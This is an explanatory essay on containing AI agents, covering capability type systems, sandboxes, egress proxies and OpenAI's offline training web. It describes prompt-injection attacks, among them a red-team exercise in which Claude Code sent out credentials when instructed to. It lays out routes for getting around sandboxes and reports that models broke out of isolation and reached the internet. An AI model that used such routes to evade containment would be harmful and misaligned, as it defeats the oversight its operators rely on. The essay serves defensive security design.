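String ->{f} Unit
```

`String` means the function takes text, and `Unit` means it returns no useful value. The braces list the capabilities the function may use. A function that converts text to uppercase has the type `String -> String`, without braces, because it uses no capabilities. Odersky and colleagues call such a function pure. The compiler infers most of these lists and rejects code that uses a capability missing from the declared type.

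In E and Joe-E, a function's type doesn't record which references the function holds. When the type does record them, a library can require one part of a program to have no side effects while the rest reads files and uses the network. TACIT's protection for secrets depends on this requirement.

The types also limit how long an agent can keep a capability. To work in a folder, the agent calls `requestFileSystem` at the start of a block of code, and the capability for the folder exists only inside that block. The caretaker pattern lets a program keep a reference that no longer works, but TACIT's compiler rejects any program that would keep the reference after the block ends. In one test, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from its block. The compiler rejected the program because each handle's type included the folder capability, which would expire at the end of the block. An agent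 can return text it has read, because text contains no capability.

The agent chooses which folder to name in its request, which looks rather like the ambient authority that capability designers wanted to eliminate, but the operator's settings limit what it may name. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a newer copy of the documentation, operators can list the folders, commands and network hosts that agents may request. By default, agents can request folders only within the directory where the server started. TACIT thus resembles an access list until it grants a request, and then the capability rules apply.

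#### What safe mode forbids

Ordinary Scala has features that let a program bypass the compiler's tracking of its capabilities. A cast can make the compiler treat a value as having a different type, without proof, so an agent could use one to present a function that writes to a file as a pure function. Reflection, which finds and calls code by name while the program runs, would offer another way around the types. Scala's "safe mode" forbids both, along with annotations that turn off checks. It also hides the parts of the standard library that nobody has approved as safe, including the global print functions. Joe-E needed the same taming process for Java's library.

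Exceptions are harder to ban, because dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause one almost anywhere. TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values that represent failure. The compiler also prevents programs from storing capabilities inside exceptions, which closes a leak that Joe-E's designers had found in Java.

Researchers have proved that the core of capture checking is sound and have checked the proofs by machine. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds such a proof for an extension that lets a type refer to a whole kind of capability instead of naming each one. Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

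### Summarizing contracts the agent can't read

Odersky and colleagues' main example is an agent that has to compare a set of confidential contracts and summarize what has changed. The agent's model runs on another company's servers, so the text of the contracts must not reach it. Wording in the contracts must not steer the agent either.

The document database returns each contract in a wrapper called `Classified`, which has three operations. `reveal` returns the content, but it requires a capability that the agent doesn't have. `aggregate` combines two wrapped values into a wrapped pair. `map` applies a function to the content and wraps the result, and it accepts only pure functions. The agent also gets an output file, a function that compares two texts, and a function named `summarize`, which passes text to a second model that has no tools and no memory of earlier requests.

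The agent writes a program that fetches two versions of a contract, combines them with `aggregate`, and uses `map` to compare them. The result, `changes`, is a wrapped description of the differences. The next line could be either of these:

```
changes.map(text => summarize(text))   // accepted
changes.map(text => println(text))     // rejected
```

Both lines apply a function to the secret text. `summarize` needs no capability, so the function in the first line is pure, and the program gets back a wrapped summary. `println` in the second line would print the text where the agent's model could read it. Printing requires an input/output capability, which the compiler adds to the function's type. Since `map` accepts only functions whose types list no capabilities, the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. It also rejects a function that tries to write the text to a file from inside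 `map`.

The compiler has no way to verify that the second model forgets what it reads. Whoever builds the harness has to ensure that.

The user can still read the summary. If the program prints the wrapped value outside `map`, TACIT shows the actual text on the user's terminal and sends the agent only the placeholder `Classified(****)`. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute the length with `map`, and again only the user sees the answer. The newer version of TACIT protects passwords and access keys in the same way. An agent can log in to an approved website by attaching a wrapped key to its request, without ever seeing the key.

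An instruction planted in one of the contracts reaches only the summarizing model. That model might write a misleading summary, much as a malicious calendar entry can alter the email to John Doe, but it can't send the contracts anywhere. Unwrapped text, such as an ordinary web page, can still influence the model that writes the programs. CaMeL protects better against this because its planner reads no web pages.

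Odersky and colleagues list several advantages of TACIT over CaMeL. CaMeL's version of Python doesn't let the planner define functions, while TACIT's agents can define them, including recursive ones, because the compiler can check each function from its declared type. They also argue that CaMeL loses track of a value once it enters a model's conversation as plain text. This objection matters less for single requests, because the planner in the design Willison describes sees only what the user typed. It becomes serious in a long conversation if the results of earlier requests go back to the planner. In TACIT, wrapped values stay wrapped from one turn to the next.

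TACIT's rules should also suit agents that delegate work. An agent could give a helper agent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler would reject any code from the helper that needed more. Odersky and colleagues have not yet evaluated this fully.

### Does the wrapper stop leaks in practice?

Odersky and colleagues built a test around a software project with a folder of secrets containing access keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the functions that a web application offers or summarizing a confidential incident report. They paired each task with 10 planted instructions of increasing sophistication, for 120 trials. Another 11 trials had openly malicious tasks and no planted text. In five of these, the user simply asked for secrets, and in the other six, the user pretended to have the authority to see them.

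Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Trials without a leak | With the wrapper | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious tasks | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
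| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all trials | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, planted instructions | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious tasks | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, all trials | 100% | 91.6% |

The overall percentages make the unprotected agents look safer than they were, because 120 of the 131 trials used planted instructions, and both models resisted nearly all of those. The models differed much more clearly on the 11 malicious tasks. Without the wrapper, MiniMax gave up secrets in eight of them and Claude in two, both involving a false claim of authority. These rates are rough because there were so few tasks.

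The perfect score with the wrapper is a check on TACIT's implementation, because the agent's own resistance to attack makes no difference to the result. If the compiler and the library work correctly, the score has to be 100%, and a single leak would have revealed a bug. The check is a modest one. It consisted of 262 trials with a fixed set of attacks, which provide little evidence of how TACIT would hold up against an attacker who studies its code for mistakes. The trials do show that keeping secrets no longer depended on which model was running. The agents still completed most of their ordinary tasks with the wrapper in place.

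Odersky and colleagues then adapted TACIT to AgentDojo's four standard domains (banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel) without changing the benchmark's tasks or attacks. They ran more than 900 attack trials on each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, for which CaMeL results had already been reported. One attack succeeded. A user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, including the recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the answer contained the second hotel's name.

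TACIT's policy allows public reviews to reach the user, so Odersky and colleagues blame the benchmark's scoring. They are right that the type system enforced the policy, but a user who trusts the agent might well act on a recommendation that an attacker wrote. CaMeL's published results for the same models also include one successful attack, in the banking domain. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many of these attacks would have succeeded without either system.

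### LACUNA: filling a gap in a running program

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a paper by a team that includes all of TACIT's creators, put the model's code inside the program that runs the agent. The program contains a gap at the point where it needs an answer. For example, a programmer who wants the prime numbers from a list called `xs` could write:

```
val primes: List[Int] = agent("find the primes in xs")
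```

The declared type requires the answer to be a list of whole numbers. When the program reaches this line, LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type and the surrounding code. The model writes Scala code, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had typed it at that spot, so it can use `xs`, which is available there. If the compiler finds an error, LACUNA sends the error message back to the model, which can try again up to a set number of times.

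The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model asked to subtract 50 from an account balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. The model's first line subtracts 50, but its second returns a sentence instead. The compiler detects the mismatch and rejects the code, so neither line runs and the balance is still 100. A language such as Python would detect such an error only on reaching the second line, after the first had already changed the balance.

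Zhao and colleagues count this all-or-nothing check among LACUNA's advantages over earlier defenses, including TACIT. But TACIT also compiles each program in full before running it, so a rejected program has no effect there either. The check does not help with code that the compiler accepts, which can send one email and then fail before sending the second.

LACUNA differs from TACIT more clearly in where the model's code runs and what it controls. A TACIT agent runs in an ordinary loop and submits programs to a separate Scala session. In LACUNA, the model's code becomes part of the program that contains the gap. It can use that program's variables, run loops, and create further gaps for smaller tasks. For a report on several topics, the model might write code that opens one gap per topic, runs them in parallel, and opens another gap to write the report. The compiler checks the code for each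 gap when the program reaches that gap.

If LACUNA's capability checks are switched on, the model's code in each gap can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program. A developer can open one gap where the code can read a file but has no network access, and a later gap where it can use the network but can't read the file. An instruction hidden in the file then can't make the first piece of code send the contents anywhere. The code also can't save a capability for later. In one example, the compiler accepts code that reads a file and returns the text, but rejects code that returns a function for reading files, because that function would keep the capability after the block that permits it had ended.

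These checks are optional in LACUNA but always on in TACIT. Without them, the compiler still catches missing names and values of the wrong type, but it doesn't control which files or networks the code can reach. Zhao and colleagues also recommend safe mode, because without it the code can use reflection or start other programs without holding any capability.

LACUNA handles wrapped secrets more flexibly than TACIT. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function it passes to `map` before any model has seen the content, so the function can't adapt if a contract has an unexpected layout. In LACUNA, that function can contain a gap of its own, which a trusted model on the user's computer fills once the content is available. That model can read the contract and write code to suit it. The compiler applies the same rule against side effects to the new code, so the code can't send the contract out.

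Zhao and colleagues tested the compiler's checks without a model on about 400 combinations of program and inserted code, and all behaved as expected. They also ran LACUNA on AgentDojo with the two models that Odersky and colleagues had used for TACIT. Seven attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini, compared with one in total against TACIT.

Zhao and colleagues don't describe the eight cases individually, but they point to a limit of the design that would explain them. The compiler stops code from using a capability the developer withheld. But if an attacker gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs, the code passes every check. Giving a gap more capabilities than its task needs makes such misuse easier, and the compiler can't detect the unnecessary ones.

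## The case for general tools inside a sandbox

TACIT and LACUNA require someone to decide beforehand which functions, folders and hosts the agent's code may use. For a coding agent, that is hard to do well. Fixing a failing test may require a compiler, a debugger, a local database or a throwaway script, and often nobody knows which until the agent has looked at the failure. Designers who favor containment instead provide a shell, a file system and ordinary software, and list only the places the agent's effects may reach.

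Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* defends this approach. Anthropic thinks a coding agent has limited use unless it can work with the user's files, shell and network, so the engineering problem is to cap the "blast radius", meaning the most damage the agent could do if everything else went wrong. Forbidden actions are as hard to list as useful ones. Anthropic finds that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at reaching a goal by a route nobody thought to prohibit. A sandbox limits what the agent can affect, whichever route it takes. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

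Anthropic also trains its models to resist planted instructions. On one benchmark, about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so there was nothing suspicious for the model to detect, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have helped.

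Running one prompt 25 times isn't enough to reliably estimate how often such tricks work, but the result is good evidence that a model's judgment shouldn't be the last line of defense. It doesn't favor sandboxes over removal, though, because an agent with no function for reading files outside the project would have been just as safe.

### What a confined program can still leak

The problem of limiting a program's effects predates shell agents by half a century. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to the service's owner. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong results, a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is to run such a program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except its caller.

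Lampson lists ways a service might leak information and sorts them into three kinds of channel, each of which has a counterpart for an agent.

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service writes the data to a file that its owner can read | A shared folder or cache that outlives the session |
| Legitimate | The service encodes the data in its bill | The finished patch, or a request to an approved server |
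| Covert | The service varies its use of the machine, and another program notices the change in speed | The timing of requests, or the load on a shared processor |

Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He calls this impractical, because even an innocent request to the operating system can leak something. He therefore allows a confined program to call others if each is either trusted or also confined. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

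Lampson proposes masking the legitimate and covert channels, which means the caller determines everything that goes into them. A customer who can calculate the bill from published prices will notice if it encodes extra information. To mask a covert channel, the operating system might slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until its behavior matches what the caller specified. An option with less overhead is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

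Agents make the legitimate channels much harder to close. A patch may contain thousands of lines, which can hide far more information than the few bits a bill can carry, and the user can't specify those lines in advance without doing the agent's work. Anthropic also tells users of Claude Code that the agent sends their prompts and the files it reads to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox. Nobody who uses a remote model can meet Lampson's standard unless they trust the model's provider. In practice, agent sandboxes have the more modest purpose of protecting the host from damage and closing the widest channels.

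### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

To open a file or a network connection, a program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the confined code can still reach. This matters because a flaw in any part it can reach may let the code out.

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What could let code out |
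|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The whole kernel, minus any calls a filter blocks | One flaw in a reachable part of the kernel, or a loose rule |
| Container | The whole kernel, minus any calls a filter blocks | The same, or a host folder or connection shared by mistake |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A short list of system calls | Flaws in both gVisor's kernel and the host's |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The processor, and the software that runs the virtual machine | A flaw in that software or in the processor |
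| Separate computer | The network, if there is one | A flaw in something the network reaches |

**Restricted processes** are the lightest option. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program a limited view of the file system, and a seccomp filter makes the kernel refuse certain system calls. Seatbelt imposes similar limits on macOS. gVisor's developers object that a program confined this way is "only one system call away from host compromise", and add that a filter works best when it is written for one program. A shell agent may run any program, so its filter has to let most calls through.

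The advantage of a restricted process is speed. An agent may run hundreds of short commands, and *Sandlock* (2026) argues that a container is excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its design uses only Linux features that don't need administrator rights, and is meant to start in under 10 milliseconds.

**Containers** give a group of programs their own view of the files, running processes and network. The programs' system calls still go straight to the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes. How much a container protects depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* includes an example that cuts the container off from outside networks, makes its system files read-only and limits it to 100 processes. A container with the user's home folder mounted inside would protect much less.

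gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. When a confined program requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and returns it without involving the host. The Sentry never passes the program's system calls through to the host, and it makes only a restricted set of its own. A helper process, the Gofer, handles file access that the Sentry isn't allowed to perform.

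The extra layer slows some work. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at full speed under gVisor, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, calls the overhead negligible because gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to a network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That judgment is reasonable for agents that mostly call a remote model, but a coding agent that builds a large project opens thousands of files, so the slowdown would be noticeable.

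**Small virtual machines** give the confined code its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel is still confined, because to escape it must also get past the virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates hardware for the virtual machine. Amazon first ran its Lambda service on traditional virtual machines. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), the company built Firecracker because customers wanted faster scaling than those could provide. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the design, which leaves out most of the imitated devices and so removes code that might contain flaws. According to Anthropic's guide, Firecracker can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a similar sandbox for coding agents on macOS, lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox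 among the commercial agent platforms that use Firecracker.

The ranking of virtual machines above gVisor is less certain than the ranking of both above plain containers. Anthropic rates the isolation of both as "excellent" if they are set up correctly. Virtual machines are often called the gold standard, including by gVisor's developers, but gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer, because the code that imitates devices can be more complicated than a system call. gVisor competes with virtual machines, so its developers have an interest in making this argument.

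**Physical separation** addresses hardware flaws. Two virtual machines on one processor share circuits, and code in one can sometimes infer the other's data from how those circuits behave. The gVisor developers cite a processor flaw of this kind that hypervisors cannot fully block when two machines run on the same core, and gVisor offers little protection against such attacks either. Giving the agent its own computer removes the shared processor and with it Lampson's covert channel through system load. Each agent then needs a whole machine, and its network link still needs limits.

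### What the seL4 proof covers

Most of these sandboxes rely on kernels and monitors that engineers have tested but not proved correct. seL4 is a small kernel that controls access through capabilities, and its developers have machine-checked proofs of many of its properties. It comes close to the trustworthy operating system that Lampson's customer needed.

The seL4 project describes several connected proofs. The functional correctness proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what a formal specification says, and another proof extends this to the machine code that the processor runs. The security proofs show that the specification prevents an application from changing data without authorization (integrity), interfering with other applications' access to resources (availability), or learning their information without authorization (confidentiality). A further proof covers a program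 that sets up the system's capabilities at startup to match a written plan.

The proofs available for the seL4 kernel depend on its configuration and the processor type. In 2026 the company Proofcraft proved confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, which completed the security proofs there, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof down to machine code only for 32-bit Armv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. Elsewhere, users have to trust the compiler. Heiser (2026) considers that a real weakness, because the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs.

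seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- The hardware works as specified, and the kernel manages the processor's caches properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information could flow. The developers know that this is false, because the proof leaves out timing channels.

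Since 2009, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Developers have found small defects outside the proofs, in the startup code and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. In July 2026, they fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, where the proofs rely on assumptions (seL4, 2026). This record is a strong argument for proof, but it also suggests that an attacker would do best to look for flaws in the assumptions.

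The sandboxes developers commonly use for agents don't run on seL4, and moving them wouldn't be simple. The seL4 project reports defects in mature but unverified configurations, including support for multiple processor cores and for Intel's virtualization features. Operators of servers that host many virtual machines would want both. Even a perfect kernel would still permit any access that somebody authorized. If the designer gives an agent a network connection, seL4's proof doesn't stop the agent from sending secrets through it.

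### Egress allowlists and credential proxies

Coding agents usually need some network access, if only to download packages. The common solution is to block the sandbox's direct network access and run a proxy, a program that forwards traffic, outside the sandbox. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through such a proxy, which checks each requested hostname against an allowlist.

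File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out keys it finds on disk. Without file limits, it could alter system files to regain network access.

An allowlist controls which hosts an agent can reach, but not what it does there. An agent that can fetch a library from a code-hosting site may also be able to publish a password there. After files leaked through one of its own approved addresses, Anthropic began to treat each entry as a capability grant, because an entry gives the agent every function the host offers. Claude Code's proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic by default and relies on the host name that the client supplies, and Anthropic warns that this may let code reach hosts that aren't on the list.

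Designers can narrow the access they grant by checking what a request does as well as where it goes. *Sandlock* supports rules for particular web addresses and types of request. Claude Code's web version routes all its GitHub traffic through a proxy that checks, for instance, that the agent is pushing only to the branch the user chose. The proxy then adds the user's real access token, so the sandbox needs only a limited credential that works with the proxy.

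*Tracekit Box* uses placeholders for the same purpose. The virtual machine holds a meaningless string in place of each password, and the proxy substitutes the real one only in requests to named hosts, and in only one part of each request. It also removes the password from any response that repeats it. Code inside the machine can therefore use the password but can't read it. The proxy is much like Hardy's compiler, because it adds its own authority to requests that somebody else wrote. The GitHub proxy's check on the branch keeps it from becoming a confused deputy.

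According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version first runs a setup phase with network access and any secrets it needs to install software. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

### How Claude Code and Codex set their limits

On a user's own computer, both products rely on restricted processes. They use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Their documentation from 2026 describes these defaults:

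| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No, the user or an administrator turns it on | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network | No approved hosts at first | Off |
| When the user is asked | When a command contacts a new host, or needs to run outside the sandbox | When the agent wants to edit files outside the project or use the network |

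Claude Code restricts reading less than writing. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access. Both products stop commands from changing certain settings inside the project folder, because an agent that could edit its own settings could give itself more access.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its functions for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules, and any tool servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, though an administrator can forbid this. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, which is a poor choice for anyone who relies on the boundary.

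Codex users can have a second model review requests to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI (2026) does this for its own staff. The company's network policy allows expected hosts, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that only view proposed code changes on GitHub.

Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which is the best-known figure for the benefit of sandboxing. It measures interruptions, not harm prevented. But users were already approving nearly every prompt, so most of the prompts it removed probably weren't protecting them, and the sandbox limits commands that a tired user would have approved without checking.

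Anthropic uses stronger isolation for users who can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Its chatbot runs code in temporary gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects, and it can make a folder read-only or prevent deletions. In the first version, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the loop out because the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the agent still executes code inside the virtual machine. Some corporate customers complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it.

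### Do the advantages hold up?

The most obvious advantage of a sandbox is that the agent can write in any language. TACIT's guarantees depend on Scala's compiler, whereas an operating system applies the same limits to a Python script, a compiled program and any process either one starts.

Supporters also expect existing software to run unchanged. This is truer of virtual machines than of lighter sandboxes. gVisor can't run software that needs a kernel feature its developers haven't reimplemented. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, and most database clients can't connect even to an approved host because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. Anthropic's usual remedy is to run such commands outside the sandbox with the user's full access. If the agent can edit a file that one of those commands runs, it can use the command to get around the sandbox.

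A single boundary can also cover every tool. The designer of the four-function agent has to make each function safe, while a new tool inside a virtual machine inherits the existing limits. Claude Code's shell-only sandbox doesn't cover its other tools. Anthropic recommends putting the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a process-level sandbox before letting it run unattended without permission prompts.

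Finally, a sandbox can be disposable. An overlay file system records the agent's changes in a separate layer, so the user can inspect them and discard any unwanted ones without deleting the whole workspace. *Sandlock* includes a similar preview. None of this can undo changes outside the sandbox, such as the deletion of records from a remote database through an approved connection.

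## The case for using both

A sandbox can't undo a deletion in a remote database, but the designer can prevent one by giving the agent a read-only credential. Containment, in turn, can limit harm that removal leaves possible. The four-function agent's weakness is that it can edit the tests it runs, and running them in a virtual machine would confine their effects.

These examples suggest that removal and containment are the ends of one scale, and that a designer can choose a different point on it for each action. Codex's cloud version already works this way, since OpenAI removes the setup secrets before the agent starts, then lets the agent run any command on what is left.

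### Five cases in the middle

Many common limits are hard to classify as one or the other. For five of them, the table shows whether the forbidden action is missing altogether or present but blocked.

| Limit | Absent or refused? | Who enforces it | If the enforcer has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with no network device | Absent, as there is no device to send through | The virtual machine monitor | Code may take over the monitor and use the host's network |
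| WebAssembly module with no imports | Absent, as the module can only compute in its own memory | The runtime that loads the module | Code may reach the runtime's memory and act with its permissions |
| Capsicum process that keeps only its open file handles | Refused, whatever file the process names | The operating system's kernel | A missed check opens one file, and a worse flaw gives up the machine |
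| Read-only credential | Refused, though the agent can send the request to write | The remote service | The service carries out the write |
| Allowlist of network hosts | Refused, though the agent can ask for any host | The proxy | The request goes out |

A design removes an action only from a particular interface. The host under the virtual machine still has a network card, but the monitor keeps the guest from using it, so removing the guest's ability to send data depends on containment. The guest can still delete every file on its own disk, and the virtual machine only contains the damage. "Removal" and "containment" therefore describe how a design treats one action at one interface, and most products do some of each.

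The two ends of the scale still fail differently. A proxy receives the complete dangerous request, and one wrong decision by the proxy lets it through. A guest program without a network card can't make that request at all. It would need to exploit a flaw serious enough to give it control of the virtual machine monitor, and then reach the network from there. Careless configuration can undo either limit, though. For example, an operator who attaches a network device by mistake restores the guest's network access.

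Another weakness of a read-only credential is that it limits only the requests that use it. If the agent finds a credential with write access on the disk, it can use that one to write to the remote service. A designer who relies on a read-only credential therefore also has to keep stronger credentials where the agent can't get them.

### Sandboxes made of capabilities

Capsicum is a part of FreeBSD, a Unix operating system, that builds a sandbox out of capabilities. A program that uses Capsicum first opens the files it needs and then switches itself into capability mode, which takes away its ambient authority for good. From then on it can use only the file descriptors, or open handles, that it holds. An image decoder might work like this:

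```
input  = open("photo.jpg", read only)
output = open("photo.bmp", write only)
enter_capability_mode()
decode(input, output)            # works
open("/home/ana/passwords.txt")  # fails
```

The last line fails even if Ana started the decoder and owns the file. Flags on each descriptor limit what the decoder can do with it, so the decoder can't write to `input`. Network connections are descriptors too, so a decoder with no network descriptor can't send the picture to another machine.

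Miller's four ways to obtain a reference all have counterparts in capability mode. A process enters the mode with some descriptors already open. It can create new objects, such as a pipe for passing data. It can start a child process that inherits its descriptors. It can also receive descriptors from another process over a local socket, so a trusted helper can let the user pick a file and hand over only that file, as CapDesk did.

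Joe-E can put similar limits on an image decoder only if the decoder is written in Joe-E, whereas Capsicum can confine one written in C or any other language because the kernel enforces the limits. However, Capsicum adds the whole kernel to the trusted base. Somebody also has to modify the decoder to enter capability mode at the right moment, and any later attempt to load a color profile by name will fail. A shell could do very little in this mode because it mainly finds programs and files by name. Capsicum therefore suits the tools behind an agent's narrow functions better than it suits a general-purpose agent.

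CloudABI took the idea further by giving programs a complete interface based on Capsicum, without the parts of Unix that didn't fit. Its developers abandoned it in 2020 for lack of interest and recommended the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) instead.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled code, which a program called a runtime loads and runs. A WebAssembly module can calculate and use its own block of memory. To do anything else, it has to call an imported function, which the runtime supplies when it loads the module. A module with no imports can't even read the clock. As with Joe-E code, its processing time needs a separate limit.

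WASI is a standard set of imports for files, clocks and other services. Its file functions resemble Capsicum's. The runtime first opens one or more folders and gives the module a handle for each. To open a file, the module supplies a folder handle and a name inside that folder, and no function accepts a path from the top of the disk. An operator could run the four-function agent's tests this way, with a handle for a copy of the repository and no network functions, if the project and its tests compile to WebAssembly.

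The runtime must catch links that lead out of the folder, just as the four-function agent's file functions must. It is also an ordinary program with ambient authority, so a flaw in it could let a hostile module do anything the runtime's user is allowed to do. Running the runtime inside a restricted process or a small virtual machine limits the damage if a module escapes the runtime.

### What TACIT leaves to a sandbox

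TACIT is close to the removal end of the scale, but its design also uses containment. Odersky and colleagues require capabilities to regulate all effects that matter for safety, "except those that can be contained at runtime". Exceptions are among the effects they contain at runtime.

External commands leave a larger gap. TACIT compiles and checks only the Scala code that the agent submits. If the operator approves a build tool, TACIT's library controls whether the agent may start it, but the compiler never examines the tool or the scripts it runs. The tool then runs with whatever permissions the operating system gives it. External commands therefore need their own sandbox. Without one, an agent that can edit a build script can regain the capabilities that TACIT's type system removed.

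A sandbox would be a poor substitute for the types, however. In the contracts example, the agent's program may read the contracts and return results to a model on another company's servers. An operating system can block that channel or leave it open, but it has no practical way to let a placeholder through while holding back the text of a contract, because both are bytes. TACIT's compiler can enforce that difference because each value's type records whether it is secret.

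### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI combined removal and containment on a much larger scale in 2026, after its models broke out of isolation in the summer and one reached the internet again in September. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first stage, in which the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

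Some of the changes were removals. OpenAI took out shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the permissions that an account keeps whether or not its current task needs them. Others were containment measures, including stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code written by a model and for software that could be compromised by processing a model's output. OpenAI also set out to design the network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

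The second stage came in October, with OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that models in training now search and browse a cached copy of the web. OpenAI collected and indexed a large number of pages for this copy rather than drop web tasks from training. As 程 (2026) explains in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, frontier models need practice at finding information and operating websites, and training without it would no longer resemble their later work.

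| Power | What OpenAI did with it | What limits it now |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting live websites through the search and browsing tools | Removed | The tools lead only to saved pages |
| Practicing search and browsing | Replaced with a substitute | The choice of pages in the store |
| Running code and operating a computer | Contained | A container inside a small virtual machine |
| Using the links that carry measurements, logs and identity checks | Contained | Firewalls and rules on access to cloud services |

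OpenAI's offline browsing tool cannot reach live sites, but a model that can run code can still write a program that tries to contact one, and then only the surrounding barriers stop it. OpenAI has therefore removed live web access from the browsing tool but relies on containment to block it when the model runs code.

A saved page that substitutes for a live one can't receive a stolen password or place an order, but it can still contain text that misleads the model. It also gives the model less to practice on, because it doesn't respond as a working website does. WebArena, an independent research project, provides working copies of shopping sites, forums and software-development platforms that researchers can host themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). An agent can create a repository there, and the test checks that the repository exists, without affecting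 a real company.

The same article explains that the firewalls and identity rules outside the physical server are supposed to keep working even if a model takes control of that server. Readers on the forum Hacker News asked why OpenAI didn't just unplug the network cable. OpenAI answered that the system needs some outside connections to collect measurements, keep logs and manage identities. These connections are the least satisfactory part of the design, because OpenAI could neither remove nor replace them, and in its own tests nearly all of them had flaws that gave models some access to the internet.

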